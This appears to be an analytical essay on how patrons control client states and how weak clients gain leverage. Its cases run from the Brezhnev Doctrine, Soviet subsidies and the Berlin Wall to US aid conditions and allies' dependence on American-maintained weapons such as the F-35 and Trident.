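Sergei Kovalev defended the invasion of Czechoslovakia in *The International Obligations of Socialist Countries*, published in *Pravda* on 26 September 1968. He granted that every communist party was free to choose its country's path, but said its decisions must not damage socialism at home, the basic interests of other socialist countries or the workers' movement abroad. In his view, a party therefore answered to the other socialist countries as well as to its own people. He argued that NATO troops might approach the Soviet border if Czechoslovakia became neutral, so its neighbours had a right to prevent this. He told those who called the invasion illegal that law was subordinate to the class struggle.

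Kovalev did not specify who decides when socialism is in danger. In practice Moscow decided, as Britain decided what paramountcy required of an Indian prince. Kovalev attributed the demand for neutrality to "anti-socialist forces", since Dubček's government had not made it.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, repeated at the Polish party's congress on 12 November that when hostile forces tried to turn a socialist country back towards capitalism, it became a problem for all socialist countries. But he called sending troops an extraordinary step. NZPA-Reuter's *Invaders Seek to Justify Action* reported that a Czechoslovak delegate was due to speak the next day, after hearing several of the invaders justify themselves.

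Western critics called this "limited sovereignty". Mitchell (1972), in *The Brezhnev Doctrine and Communist Ideology*, notes that the phrase was widely treated as the heart of the doctrine. Soviet writers rejected it because, in their view, a socialist country's sovereignty included its socialism. Kovalev could therefore claim that the invaders were defending Czechoslovakia's sovereignty. Under this definition, a people could never use its sovereignty to give up communism, which was the limit the critics meant. The historian Anthony Kemp-Welch quotes Poland's leader, Władysław Gomułka, as saying more bluntly in 1968, "To Hell with Sovereignty".

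The doctrine was less new than many western writers thought. It closely resembled the Soviet defence of the 1956 invasion of Hungary, according to the encyclopedia entry *Brezhnev Doctrine*.

### Romania, Hungary and Poland

Within these limits, the satellites differed a good deal. Romania had the freest foreign policy. Soviet troops left in 1958. In 1967 Romania established diplomatic relations with West Germany without waiting for its allies, and it kept its relations with Israel when its allies broke theirs off. Its leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, refused to join the invasion of Czechoslovakia and publicly condemned it. But at home he ran one of the strictest regimes in the bloc.

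Hungary did roughly the opposite. In January 1968 János Kádár, whom Moscow had installed after the 1956 revolution, stopped giving most state firms compulsory production targets and let them respond more to prices. But in April, The Press' *Russia Attacks Liberalism* (1968) reported his full support for the Warsaw Pact and Comecon, and his rejection of the idea that national interests came before international ones. That August he sent troops to Czechoslovakia.

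Poland kept private farms and a powerful Catholic Church. When Gomułka returned to power in October 1956, Khrushchev flew to Warsaw to object, and Soviet troops began moving towards the city. Gomułka promised to keep Poland in the Warsaw Pact under communist rule, and Khrushchev accepted him. Most collective farms then broke up, and the government released the head of the Polish Church from detention.

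In each case, a government had some freedom in one domain and conformed in others. Gomułka came close to trading conformity for freedom. Ceaușescu made no such trade, because he wanted strict party rule anyway and ordinary Romanians were the ones who suffered under it. Romania also had no border with a NATO member, so its disobedience was less dangerous to Moscow. Moscow could tolerate an independent foreign policy or a reformed economy if the communist party was secure, but Dubček could not obtain domestic political freedom through loyalty in foreign policy.

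### Did Moscow exploit its satellites or subsidise them?

In the first years after the war, the Soviet Union took reparations from East Germany, Hungary and Romania and bought Polish coal at very low prices. The economists Michael Marrese and Jan Vanous thought that by the 1970s it was subsidizing the satellites instead. Moscow sold them fuel for less than it could have earned in the West and paid more for their machinery than Western buyers would have.

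To measure this, they divided trade into six groups, including fuels, machinery and food. For each group, they compared Soviet prices in trade with socialist countries and with the West, which gave a separate exchange rate between rubles and dollars. They then used these rates to convert Soviet exports and imports into dollars and took the difference, after allowing for any trade deficit the satellite would have to repay.

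Suppose Bulgaria trades a billion rubles' worth of machinery for a billion rubles' worth of Soviet fuel. The trade balances in rubles. To illustrate the method, Crane converts the fuel at two dollars per ruble and the machinery at half a dollar. The fuel is then worth $2 billion and the machinery $500 million, so the subsidy is $1.5 billion. If the machinery were worth a dollar per ruble, the subsidy would fall to $1 billion.

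Most of the criticism concerns that machinery rate, because nobody knew how much worse a Bulgarian machine was than a German one. Another economist, Raimund Dietz, found that Marrese and Vanous's rates implied that the prices of Soviet exports, relative to imports, had improved more in trade with eastern Europe than with the West. That is implausible, because energy made up more of what Moscow sold to the West, and energy prices had soared. Crane therefore treats their total, about $110 billion in 1984 prices for 1970 to 1984, as an upper bound. (The yearly figures he prints add up to about $118 billion.)

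Critics also disagreed about what the subsidy was for. In *Soviet Subsidies to Eastern Economies*, Vanous and Marrese (1982) argued that Moscow was paying for the allegiance of the ruling parties, and for benefits like military bases and votes in international bodies. Brada (1988), in *Interpreting the Soviet Subsidization of Eastern Europe*, thought any closed trading group would produce similar transfers. Fuel was plentiful inside Comecon and capital was scarce, so fuel was cheap there and machinery expensive. By his figures, Denmark gained $249 per person from similar price differences within the European Community, though few people would say it was selling its allegiance. Bulgaria, the largest gainer in the Soviet bloc, averaged about $58 per person a year from 1974 to 1978 by the same figures.

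Crane tested Brada's idea by predicting each country's subsidy from its capital per worker, the share of its energy that it produced itself, and the gap between Comecon and world oil prices.

| Country | Marrese and Vanous's estimate per person, 1970–82 | Crane's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| East Germany | $1,770 | $1,550 |
| Bulgaria | $1,710 | $1,570 |
| Czechoslovakia | $1,440 | $1,300 |
| Hungary | $980 | $1,340 |
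| Poland | $530 | $220 |
| Romania | $80 | $530 |

The predictions fit fairly well, which suggests that economic structure explains much of the pattern. But Romania got far less than predicted. Crane thinks Moscow punished Romania's independence by charging it world prices in hard currency for oil, though Brada points out that Romania had also chosen to shift trade to the West.

Brada's theory explains why the prices differed but not why Moscow accepted them. Crane argues that Soviet leaders passed on the oil price rises of the 1970s slowly because they feared unrest. From 1975 Comecon prices followed a five-year average of world prices. In 1980 the satellites paid about 75 rubles a tonne for Soviet oil when the world price was 160, and by 1983 they paid 139. CIA analysts also concluded that Moscow had gained from higher oil prices but had not taken full advantage of them. The satellites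 still felt squeezed because by 1982 they had to export about 48% more goods than in 1970 to get the same amount of Soviet goods.

Cheap oil may not have been a good bargain for the satellites either. Vanous and Marrese themselves thought the subsidy probably did not make up for the loss of sovereignty, because an independent eastern Europe would have been far more productive. If they were right, both sides lost, since the Soviet Union gave up export earnings and the satellites were stuck with an economic system that held them back.

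### Poland, 1980–81

In August 1980, strikes in Poland gave rise to Solidarity, an independent trade union that soon had nearly ten million members. That month, Soviet leaders set up a commission on Poland under Mikhail Suslov, the party's chief ideologist. Kramer (1999), in *Soviet Deliberations During the Polish Crisis, 1980-1981*, shows that Suslov dominated policy along with foreign minister Andrei Gromyko, defence minister Dmitri Ustinov and KGB head Yuri Andropov.

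Soviet leaders wanted the Poles to crush Solidarity themselves. In April 1981 Andropov and Ustinov secretly met Poland's party leader and General Wojciech Jaruzelski, its prime minister, and pressed them to introduce martial law, according to the Center for History and New Media's *The Politburo Discusses Solidarity*. Jaruzelski became party leader in October but still hesitated. The Bukovsky Archive's *Poland discussed in Soviet bloc* (2016) records that by then a Soviet official had toured East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Hungary to discuss the crisis.

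The Soviet leaders met again on 10 December, and their working notes survive as the CPSU Politburo's *Session of the CPSU CC Politburo* (1981). Poland had asked for about $1.5 billion in extra goods for the next three months. Andropov complained that Jaruzelski was making martial law conditional on this aid. The head of Soviet planning said the goods could come only from state reserves or from supplies meant for Soviet consumers.

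The freedoms Poland had kept since 1956 made the problem worse. Farmers were holding back produce from the state and selling it at high prices in private markets, and the Church was siding with Solidarity.

Andropov said, "We don't intend to introduce troops into Poland," even if Solidarity took control. He argued that the Soviet Union had to look after itself first, and that the sanctions western countries had already agreed on would be very burdensome. He wanted only to protect the supply lines to East Germany. Gromyko and Suslov also ruled out sending troops, and Suslov added that world opinion would not allow it. Kovalev's reasoning would clearly have justified intervening against a Solidarity government.

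Jaruzelski imposed martial law on 13 December with Polish forces, so the Soviet leaders never had to choose between accepting Solidarity and invading. They might have changed their minds and invaded if he had failed, and Kramer warns that the surviving record is incomplete. Jaruzelski later said that he acted to keep Soviet troops out. But *New Evidence on the Polish Crisis 1980-1982* describes notes by a Soviet marshal's aide that appear to show he was counting on those troops if martial law failed.

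Soviet leaders were unwilling to invade Poland in 1981, but they kept this secret, and Moscow did not renounce the Brezhnev Doctrine until 1989. Before then, anyone in eastern Europe who considered defying Moscow had to allow for the possibility of an invasion.

### What Moscow did not ask of Finland

| Domain | Demanded of a satellite | Demanded of Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Political system | Communist rule, under leaders Moscow accepted | A president it trusted, and sometimes a say in who joined the government |
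| Economic policy | State industry, central planning and close ties to Comecon | Some large contracts, and concessions to match western trade deals |
| Foreign policy | Active support, which Romania often withheld | No hostile alliance and no open opposition |
| Defence | Membership of the Warsaw Pact and, in four countries, Soviet bases | Consultation if Germany threatened to attack, and no bases after 1956 |
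| Public speech | Party control of the press and publishing | Restraint about the Soviet Union |
| Ability to leave | No exit from the Pact or from communism | No exit from the 1948 treaty before it expired |

The first row explains much of the rest. Many of the satellites' governments could not have survived a free election, so they needed censorship, police and often Soviet troops to stay in power, and cheap oil to keep living standards from falling. Finland's governments had voters' support and did not need Soviet troops, and Moscow charged the country world prices for oil.

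Dubček offered Moscow more than Finland ever did, including staying in the Warsaw Pact, but Moscow still refused him the freedom at home that Finns enjoyed. Czechoslovakia was more important militarily than Finland because it bordered West Germany. It also had a communist government, and if that government lost power, people in Warsaw and East Berlin might expect theirs to go next. Finland had never had a communist government, so its elections didn't show that one could be voted out.

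## When can a weak client get its way with a strong patron?

East Germany depended on Soviet soldiers and supplies as much as any other satellite. Yet in late July 1961 its leader, Walter Ulbricht, got Soviet permission to close the border in Berlin, after Moscow had refused him for eight years. Some American clients have been just as stubborn. In June 1953 South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, released about 27,000 prisoners of war to wreck an armistice that Washington was about to sign, although his army could not have held the front without American help. American officials considered removing him, but instead offered him a defence treaty and long-term economic aid if he stopped obstructing the armistice.

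In his 1971 article "The Big Influence of Small Allies", the American political scientist Robert Keohane pointed out that small allies bargained with American diplomats and also worked with government agencies and interest groups in the United States that shared their goals. James's *Influencing the United States* updates Keohane's list of tactics to bargaining, lobbying and "bonding", which means building close political and institutional ties.

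### When a threat to cut aid is empty

A client will believe a patron's threat to stop aid only if the patron would lose less by carrying it out than by tolerating defiance. Suppose the patron would lose 10 units from defiance and 40 from the client's collapse. If the patron stops aid, a sturdy client has a 10% chance of collapsing and otherwise gives in. The patron's expected loss from stopping aid is then 4 units (0.1 × 40), which is less than 10, so the threat is credible.

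| Client | What would follow a cut | Patron's expected loss | Credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sturdy | 10% chance of collapse | 4 | Yes |
| Sturdy, with a rival patron available | 10% chance of collapse and 30% chance of defection, each costing 40 | 16 | No |
| Sturdy, with a unique asset | 10% chance of collapse, and the certain loss of a base worth 8 | 12 | No |
| Fragile | 50% chance of collapse | 20 | No |
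| Fragile, with a patron that cares less | 50% chance of collapse, costing only 15 | 7.5 | Yes |

A fragile client has leverage even though it seems to have the least power, because punishing it carries a serious risk that it will collapse and the patron will lose it. Its ruler doesn't need to threaten anything, since the patron's own decision would cause the collapse. He is still gambling, because he would lose far more in a collapse than the patron would.

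The patron can respond by cutting only part of its aid. If a partial cut carried a 10% chance of collapse, the expected loss would fall back to 4, and even a fragile client would have to take the threat seriously. Whether its ruler then gave in would depend on the demand. He might sack a corrupt minister to avoid a 10% risk of collapse, but he would probably refuse a land reform that was likely to drive him from office.

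### Where the leverage comes from

A client can threaten to defect if a rival patron will take it. Albania, a small Soviet ally, sided with China in its quarrel with Moscow. In 1961 Moscow stopped its aid to Albania and withdrew its advisers. China replaced much of what Albania had lost, and the Soviet navy had to give up a submarine base on the Albanian coast. Khrushchev may have underestimated how much China would pay, or he may have thought tolerating open defiance was worse than losing a base.

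A weak client can get its way by controlling territory its patron needs, even without a rival power to turn to. In 1961 the United States voted against Portugal at the United Nations over its rule in Angola. But the American lease on an air base in the Portuguese Azores was due to expire at the end of 1962. Portugal let the Americans stay without a long-term agreement, and the United States became much less critical of Portugal over Angola. A country that hosts data centres or makes chip equipment might hope to use them in the same way.

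Clients also control information. In the early 1960s, American officials judged the war in South Vietnam partly by how many villages the South Vietnamese government said it had fortified, but many of these fortifications existed mainly on paper.

Friends in the patron's capital can help too. In 1951, US senators insisted that Japan deal with Taiwan, something the Nationalist government there could hardly have secured on its own. A patron's public promise to defend a client also gives the client leverage, because abandoning it would make the patron's other promises look doubtful.

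A client with leverage may still have to give something up. The political scientist James Morrow argued in 1991 that in an alliance between unequal states, the weaker one gives up some autonomy in return for security, for example by granting bases or changing its policies. Lake's bargain of order for obedience is similar. Morrow found that such alliances last longer than alliances between equals, which makes sense if each side provides something the other can't easily supply for itself. On this view, a client with leverage gets the same security but gives up less autonomy.

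### Ulbricht and the Berlin Wall

Before the Wall, East Germans could leave by crossing into West Berlin, and well over two million people had fled since 1949. In 1953 Soviet leaders refused to let Ulbricht close the border and told him to relax his harsh policies so that people would want to stay. He mostly ignored this advice. By 1960 he was forcing farmers into collectives, and even more people left.

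*Ulbricht and the Concrete 'Rose'* (Harrison 1993) uses then newly opened Soviet and East German archives to show how Walter Ulbricht, the East German leader, turned his state's weakness into influence over Khrushchev. Khrushchev believed that if communism failed in East Germany, people would blame the Soviet system as well. When the two leaders met in November 1960, the East Germans were asking for about $500 million in hard currency and 68 tons of gold. Khrushchev refused the gold but promised to support almost the whole East German economy. He left believing that Ulbricht would not change the border controls during Soviet negotiations with the Americans.

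Ulbricht kept up the pressure. East German officials had begun making the crossing harder that autumn without asking Moscow. In January 1961 an East German delegation on its way to Beijing turned up in Moscow unannounced. Wilson Center's *Driving the Soviets up the Wall* (2003), a summary of a talk by Harrison, reports that Ulbricht had threatened to side with China after Khrushchev denounced Stalin in 1956. But he could not easily have carried out such a threat with several hundred thousand Soviet soldiers in his country. The Chinese also feared that his plans for Berlin could lead to war.

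Khrushchev's own public statements were more useful to Ulbricht. Since 1958 Khrushchev had threatened to sign a separate peace treaty that would give East Germany control of the routes between West Germany and West Berlin. Ulbricht warned him that going back to mere propaganda for a treaty would discredit their policy.

On 15 June 1961 Ulbricht told a press conference that nobody intended to build a wall, although the journalist who asked about the border had not mentioned one. About 20,000 people fled East Germany that month and 30,000 in July. Harrison thinks Ulbricht probably meant to frighten more people into leaving so that Khrushchev would have to act, but she found no document that proves it. Khrushchev agreed in late July to close the border, and East German forces sealed it on the night of 12 August.

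Madarász (2006), reviewing Harrison's later book, thinks it is an exaggeration to say that East Germany dictated to Moscow. Moscow always had a veto, and Ulbricht did not dare to close the border without permission. Participants also disagree. According to Wiegrefe's *Who Ordered the Construction of the Berlin Wall?*, former Soviet diplomats blamed Ulbricht, while former East German party leaders blamed Khrushchev. The Wilson Center's *New Evidence on the Building of the Berlin Wall* (2011) quotes Khrushchev telling the West German ambassador that he had ordered the Wall because Ulbricht pressed for it.

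Khrushchev's veto is compatible with Ulbricht's leverage. Khrushchev could refuse Ulbricht for eight years because East Germany was not yet close to collapse. Harrison's claim is mostly about timing. She thinks Khrushchev would probably not have built the Wall when he did without Ulbricht's pressure. But Ulbricht also limited Khrushchev's choices by refusing to make East Germany a better place to live, so Khrushchev had to close the border or risk losing the country.

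Ulbricht never got the treaty or control of the routes to West Berlin. The Wall stopped the refugees, so East Germany was no longer about to collapse, and Ulbricht lost his best means of putting pressure on Moscow. Khrushchev also did not want an unruly ally to disrupt his relations with the United States.

### Conditions on American aid

The political scientist Walter Ladwig compared American aid to three governments that were fighting communist-led insurgents: the Philippines from 1947 to 1953, South Vietnam from 1957 to 1963 and El Salvador from 1979 to 1992. Sometimes the United States gave aid and public support in the hope that the client would cooperate, which Ladwig calls inducement. At other times it gave aid only after the client had done what it asked, which he calls conditionality. According to a 2018 NDU Press summary of his findings, the clients almost always complied when aid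 had conditions and never in response to inducements alone.

In 1950 the United States offered the Philippines $250 million over several years, but first required the Philippine congress to pass new taxes and a minimum wage. American officials also pressed President Elpidio Quirino to appoint Ramon Magsaysay as defence secretary. Magsaysay reformed the army, and by 1953 the Huk rebellion had largely failed.

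In late 1961 the United States asked South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, to share power more widely in return for more advisers and equipment. When he objected, the Americans dropped the demand and sent most of the help anyway. The number of American military personnel rose from under 1,000 to about 16,000 over the next two years, so Diem had good reason to think the United States would support him whatever he did. After his forces raided Buddhist temples in August 1963, President Kennedy suspended some of the aid. South Vietnamese generals took this as a sign that the United States would accept a coup, and in November they overthrew Diem and killed him.

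By 1983, the Reagan administration had to accept that its support in El Salvador was not producing the reforms it wanted, Ladwig told an interviewer in Good Authority's *The U.S. needs a new approach to counterinsurgency* (2016). At the end of that year, Vice President George Bush went there secretly and named the reforms required for aid to continue. A period of political reform followed, and Salvadorans elected José Napoleón Duarte president in 1984.

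The Belfer Center's *Take the Money and Run* is more critical, stressing the stubbornness of the Salvadoran elites and the limits of the reforms. In November 1989, after almost a decade of American aid, soldiers from an American-trained battalion murdered six Jesuit priests, their housekeeper and her daughter. The conditions on that aid had secured particular concessions but had not made the army obey the law.

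Three countries are also too few to show that conditions on aid always work. American officials may have insisted on conditions mainly when they thought the client could survive an aid cut and would give in. *Influencing Clients in Counterinsurgency* (Ladwig 2016) explains that clients resist reforms that would undermine their power. If so, even strict conditions should fail when a ruler thinks the reform threatens him more than losing the aid would.

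### Who benefits, and when it ends

Leverage often helps a client's rulers at the expense of its people. East Germany's rulers got the Berlin Wall. At least 140 people died at the Berlin border, and the state imposed 77,000 prison sentences on would-be escapers (Harrison 2021, *The Berlin Wall*). Diem used his leverage to avoid sharing power with other South Vietnamese.

A patron may also want to keep the country but not its ruler. In 1964 East German leaders were worried because Khrushchev was seeking better relations with West Germany. The CIA (1967) judged that he signed a friendship treaty with East Germany to calm them, but that the treaty changed nothing basic. Meanwhile, his son-in-law suggested in Bonn that Walter Ulbricht, the East German leader, was an obstacle. In 1971, when Moscow again wanted agreements with Bonn, Soviet leaders supported Erich Honecker in replacing Ulbricht.

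Leverage can disappear if the patron stops caring what happens to the client. In October 1972 South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, rejected peace terms that let North Vietnamese troops stay in the South, and he delayed the agreement for three months. In January 1973 President Nixon warned that he would sign without Thieu and cut off aid, and Thieu accepted nearly the same terms. By then most American soldiers had gone home and Nixon was dealing directly with Moscow and Beijing, so losing South Vietnam mattered less to the United States. Congress provided only $700 million in military aid for the year to June 1975, well below the administration's request. South Vietnam warned that it might collapse, but this no longer persuaded Congress, and Saigon fell in April 1975.

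### Testing this on a new case

Any outcome is easy to explain afterwards by claiming that the patron did or did not care. A fair test requires judging the patron's interests before the outcome is known, using evidence such as budgets, troop deployments and the terms of existing agreements.

| What to find out | Leverage should hold if | Leverage should fail if |
|---|---|---|
| What would the patron lose if the client fell? | More than by giving way, as in East Germany in 1961 | Less than by giving way, as in South Vietnam by 1973 |
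| Could someone else rule the client? | The patron sees no acceptable successor | A successor is ready, as in East Germany in 1971 |
| Would a rival support the client? | A rival can and will, as China did for Albania | No rival will, or the patron's troops prevent it |
| Can the patron withhold part of its aid? | Any cut large enough to hurt would risk collapse | It can withhold some safely, as in the Philippines in 1950 |
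| What would compliance cost the ruler? | Probably his hold on power | Something he can survive losing |

A weak client is more likely to get its way when its patron cannot easily replace its ruler, would lose much from its fall, or faces a rival for its loyalty. A client may have some of these advantages but not others. In 1963 the United States still badly wanted to keep South Vietnam out of communist hands, but it was willing to accept another leader. Diem therefore lost power, while American aid to his successors grew. This account would be wrong if a client kept winning disputes with none of these advantages.

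## Can an ally use weapons that its patron maintains?

When Congress cut military aid in 1974, South Vietnam kept its American aircraft but had to ground many for lack of fuel and spare parts. Much richer countries also own weapons they can't keep working alone. They are operationally dependent, meaning they can decide to use a weapon but need another state's help to keep using it well. A patron can withhold four kinds of help, and losing some of them harms an ally much sooner than losing others.

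| What the patron withholds | Example | Rough time before it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to use the weapon | Release of American nuclear bombs kept in Europe | None if the patron holds the weapon, otherwise only if the owner obeys |
| Data and intelligence | Warnings of missile launches | Minutes to weeks |
| Software updates | Changes that let a jet carry a new missile | Months to years |
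| Spare parts | Engines and sealed electronics | Weeks to years, depending on stocks |

A patron cannot enforce a ban on using weapons unless it also controls something the ally needs. In June 1964 President Johnson told Turkey not to use American-supplied arms to invade Cyprus, and Turkey held back. Ten years later it invaded with American arms, and Congress could only punish it afterwards by stopping supplies.

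### Is there a kill switch in the F-35?

In March 2025, after the United States suspended aid to Ukraine, European newspapers asked whether Washington could also switch off its allies' F-35s. Nineteen other countries have joined the programme for this American stealth fighter or ordered it. The head of Belgium's armed forces saw no indication that a remote shutdown was possible. The Swiss defence ministry said Switzerland needed nobody's consent to defend itself with the aircraft. On 18 March the Pentagon's F-35 office said "there is no kill switch". Lockheed Martin, which makes the jet, carries the denial on its website in *There Is No Kill Switch*. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), Lockheed said it delivers all the infrastructure and data customers need to sustain the jet.

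Nobody has produced evidence against these denials, but they don't cover what would happen if the United States stopped helping. *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* (Trevithick and Rogoway, 2025) argues that a fleet cut off from American parts and computer networks would soon become unusable.

The F-35's mission data would go out of date first. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*, these files help the aircraft tell friend from foe. The analyst Bill Sweetman, quoted by Gizmodo, calls them an "electronic battle manual". They contain models of enemy radars, which the jet uses to choose the route where it is hardest to detect. If an enemy changes its radars, a pilot relying on the old file may fly into danger.

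An American unit in Florida programs and tests these files for foreign customers. The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *F-35 PSC* explains that the customers pay the whole cost, but American policy forbids them to run independent tests outside the continental United States. Some have learned to do the work themselves. Aronson's *Italians produce first F-35 MDF* reports that Italy completed a file on its own, though within the American-run complex. If Italy lost access to the complex, it would keep the trained people but need somewhere else to test their work.

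The jet also depends on a logistics network called ALIS, which manages spare parts and loads the mission data before each flight. A newer system, ODIN, is replacing it. Lockheed controls much of the technical data needed for repairs, and customers must send many sealed electronic components back to approved facilities.

In Breaking Defense's *No, there's no 'kill switch'* (2025), Stacie Pettyjohn of CNAS said that F-35s without updates could still fly but would be much more likely to be shot down, and that they would be hard to keep flying for long without parts. Nobody knows exactly how long, because the United States has never cut off a country that was already operating the jet. Stocks of parts are probably thin. Scanlon (2026), in *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds*, reports that the full mission capable rate fell to 25% in fiscal 2025, even with American support intact.

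Israel obtained better terms than anyone else. It may operate outside ALIS and ODIN, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance. But it still needs parts from abroad, and the Florida unit lists Israel among the countries it helps with mission data. In February 2024 a Dutch appeals court ordered the Netherlands to stop exporting F-35 parts from a Dutch warehouse to Israel. Israel kept flying its F-35s because the United States was still willing to supply it.

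Other customers would have to break into the jet's software. In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, said one could "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone. Business Standard's *Dutch official's 'jailbreak' remark on US F-35 fighter jet sparks fears* notes that his remark doesn't suggest anyone has tried. Thubron (2026), in *Dutch defense chief claims F-35 could be "jailbroken like an iPhone"*, notes that the jet has more than eight million lines of code and that independent researchers cannot get one to study. A customer that succeeded would still need a supply of engine parts.

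Tuinman also argued that the Americans need Rolls-Royce engines from Britain. He was wrong about the engine, which the American company Pratt & Whitney makes, but Rolls-Royce makes the lift system for the version that lands vertically. In 2006 Britain threatened to withdraw from the programme unless it could operate the jet independently. It received assurances, but in 2009 an American official said no partner would get the source code.

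Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at the British think tank RUSI, thinks the argument about F-35 software can miss a larger dependence on the United States. If a country also relies on American targeting, long-range communications and munitions, switching to a different fighter would not make it independent. He estimates that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the F-35.

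### What is British about Trident?

Britain can fire its nuclear weapons on its own, but it can't maintain them without the United States. Britain builds the four submarines and makes the warheads, and only the prime minister can authorise a launch. Each submarine carries handwritten instructions from the prime minister in case an attack destroys the government. The United States has no code that could block a launch, and the Trident missile steers by internal sensors and the stars, so it doesn't need American satellite navigation.

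Britain's nuclear submarines carry American Trident missiles. Britain bought the right to 58 of them but does not own particular missiles. The submarines collect them from a shared pool at Kings Bay in Georgia, where the Americans service them, and Britain fits the warheads in Scotland. The warhead closely resembles an American design and uses some American non-nuclear parts. Britain had serviced Trident's predecessor, Polaris, in Scotland, but in 1982 it decided to use the American facility for Trident because this was cheaper, and so gave up the ability to do the work at home.

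A British submarine already at sea could fire without American help, but the force needs that help to keep going. In 2014 the Trident Commission, a cross-party group that included former defence secretaries, judged that the force would probably last months rather than years if the United States withdrew all cooperation. This is an informed guess, because the United States has never done so. If it refused only to service the missiles, the effect would take longer to matter. Sir Michael Quinlan, a former senior defence official, distinguished independence of operation from independence of acquisition. Britain chose only the first, while France builds its own missiles and pays much more for them.

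Britain's newest nuclear role has neither kind of independence. In June 2025 Britain announced that it would buy 12 F-35As able to carry American nuclear bombs. The United States keeps custody of such bombs until just before an approved use, so a British pilot could not drop one on a British order alone.

### Ukraine in 2025 and 2026

On 3 March 2025, three days after an argument between Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky at the White House, the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine. By 5 March it had also stopped sharing intelligence, and it soon blocked Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images bought through an American government programme. Reports differed on whether warnings of incoming missiles stopped too. The United States lifted the suspension on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

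The eight days without deliveries had little visible effect, because Ukraine had enough ammunition to fight for some months. The loss of intelligence hurt Ukraine sooner. Ukrainian officers said they could no longer find targets properly in Russia's Kursk region, and that month Russian troops retook Sudzha, the main town Ukraine held there. But Russian and North Korean forces had been closing in on the Ukrainian supply road for weeks, so Ukraine might have lost the town anyway.

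Ukraine then turned to other suppliers. In January 2026 Emmanuel Macron claimed that France was providing two-thirds of Ukraine's intelligence. That October, Zelensky said American warnings of ballistic missiles had not arrived for at least a week. France may have been providing much of Ukraine's other intelligence by then, but it could not replace those warnings.

On 13 and 14 October, Ukrainian forces found that Starshield, the military version of Elon Musk's Starlink satellite service, lost its connection above about 160 km/h. Trump was pressing Ukraine at the time to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026) reported that a Ukrainian communications specialist told followers the army had received no warning. CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine* (2026)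 reported that drones stopped in mid-flight and fell.

The limit did not directly protect the refineries. The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine's drone warfare vulnerability* (2026) cites a Ukrainian presidential adviser who said that the drones used against them fly at 70–90 km/h and don't rely on Starlink. The limit affected the fast drones that shoot down Russian attackers, and some that strike Russian troops. If someone meant the limit as pressure, it worked by making other parts of the war harder for Ukraine.

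Accounts differ on who ordered the Starshield slowdown. The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* cites two American officials and a Western one, while a senior official denied that the president had made such a request. The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had ordered the slowdown himself, but Musk said that only the US military or the president could make that decision. AP's *Zelenskyy says early warning system for Russian missile attacks resumes* reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio also denied any change in policy on intelligence or weapons. Drozdiak, McBride and Krasnolutska report in *Ukraine suspects US restricting intelligence sharing on Russian Attacks* that Ukrainian officials could not tell whether policy, weather or a technical fault was to blame.

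The warnings resumed by 20 October and the faster connections by 24 October. Zelensky meanwhile offered to stop the refinery attacks in return for Patriot air-defence missiles, according to *US resumes sharing missile intelligence with Ukraine, says Zelenskiy* (The Irish Times, 2026). Withholding data is a more convenient means of pressure than an embargo passed by Congress, because a government can deny doing it and can restore the supply within days.

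### Turkey and Iran without American parts

Congress stopped arms sales and military aid to Turkey on 5 February 1975 because Turkey had invaded Cyprus. Turkey's American-equipped forces ran short of spare parts and became less ready to fight. But like Japan, Turkey had American bases to bargain with. In July it took control of most of the American installations on its soil, including posts that monitored Soviet missile tests. Congress eased the embargo that October and ended it in 1978, although Turkish troops were still in Cyprus. In 1975 Turkey also founded Aselsan, a military electronics company, to depend less on imports.

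In July 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying Russian S-400 air-defence missiles, and Turkey never received the aircraft it had paid for. In 2016 Air Force Reserve Command had listed Turkey among the eight countries in the mission-data complex. Turkish companies made more than 900 parts for the jet, and the Pentagon spent hundreds of millions of dollars replacing them as suppliers. Turkey's removal is evidence against Tuinman's argument that shared production restrains the Americans.

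Turkey kept the Russian missiles and worked on its own stealth fighter, Kaan, which first flew in 2024. Its prototypes use American engines, and in September 2025 Turkey's foreign minister complained that Congress was holding up licences for more engines.

Iran received 79 F-14 fighters before the 1979 revolution and lost American support for them shortly before its war with Iraq. It had no friendly members of Congress and no American bases to bargain with. Many outsiders expected the fleet to stop flying soon. Iranian technicians stripped some aircraft for parts to repair others, bought smuggled parts and learned to make some parts themselves. Estimates of how many jets could fly during the war differ widely, but Iran still had some in service more than forty years later.

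Stripping some broken aircraft to repair others greatly slows the decline of a fleet. Suppose an air force has 80 jets, and each month 6% of those still flying need a part it cannot buy. Without stripping, about 38 would still be flying after a year and two after five years. If the air force strips one of every three broken jets to repair the other two, the monthly loss falls to 2%, which leaves about 63 flying after a year and 24 after five.

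Stripping one jet to repair another only works when different parts fail on different aircraft. It doesn't help if every jet has the same outdated threat file. Iran's F-14s dated from the 1970s and didn't need regular data from the United States, so an F-35 customer could not expect to last as long by the same methods.

### Galileo as insurance

Europe spent years preparing to lose access to the Global Positioning System (GPS), but the United States never cut it off. The American military runs GPS and deliberately made the civilian signal inaccurate, so that a position could be wrong by about 100 metres, until President Clinton ended the practice on 1 May 2000. Errors then fell to between 10 and 20 metres, but the United States could still have degraded the signal again.

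The European Commission had proposed a separate system, Galileo, in February 1999. It was supposed to cost a little over €3 billion, much of it private money, and to be working by 2008. The private consortium collapsed in 2007 and taxpayers took over the funding. The first services began in December 2016, almost 18 years after the proposal, and by 2020 the cost had reached roughly €10 billion.

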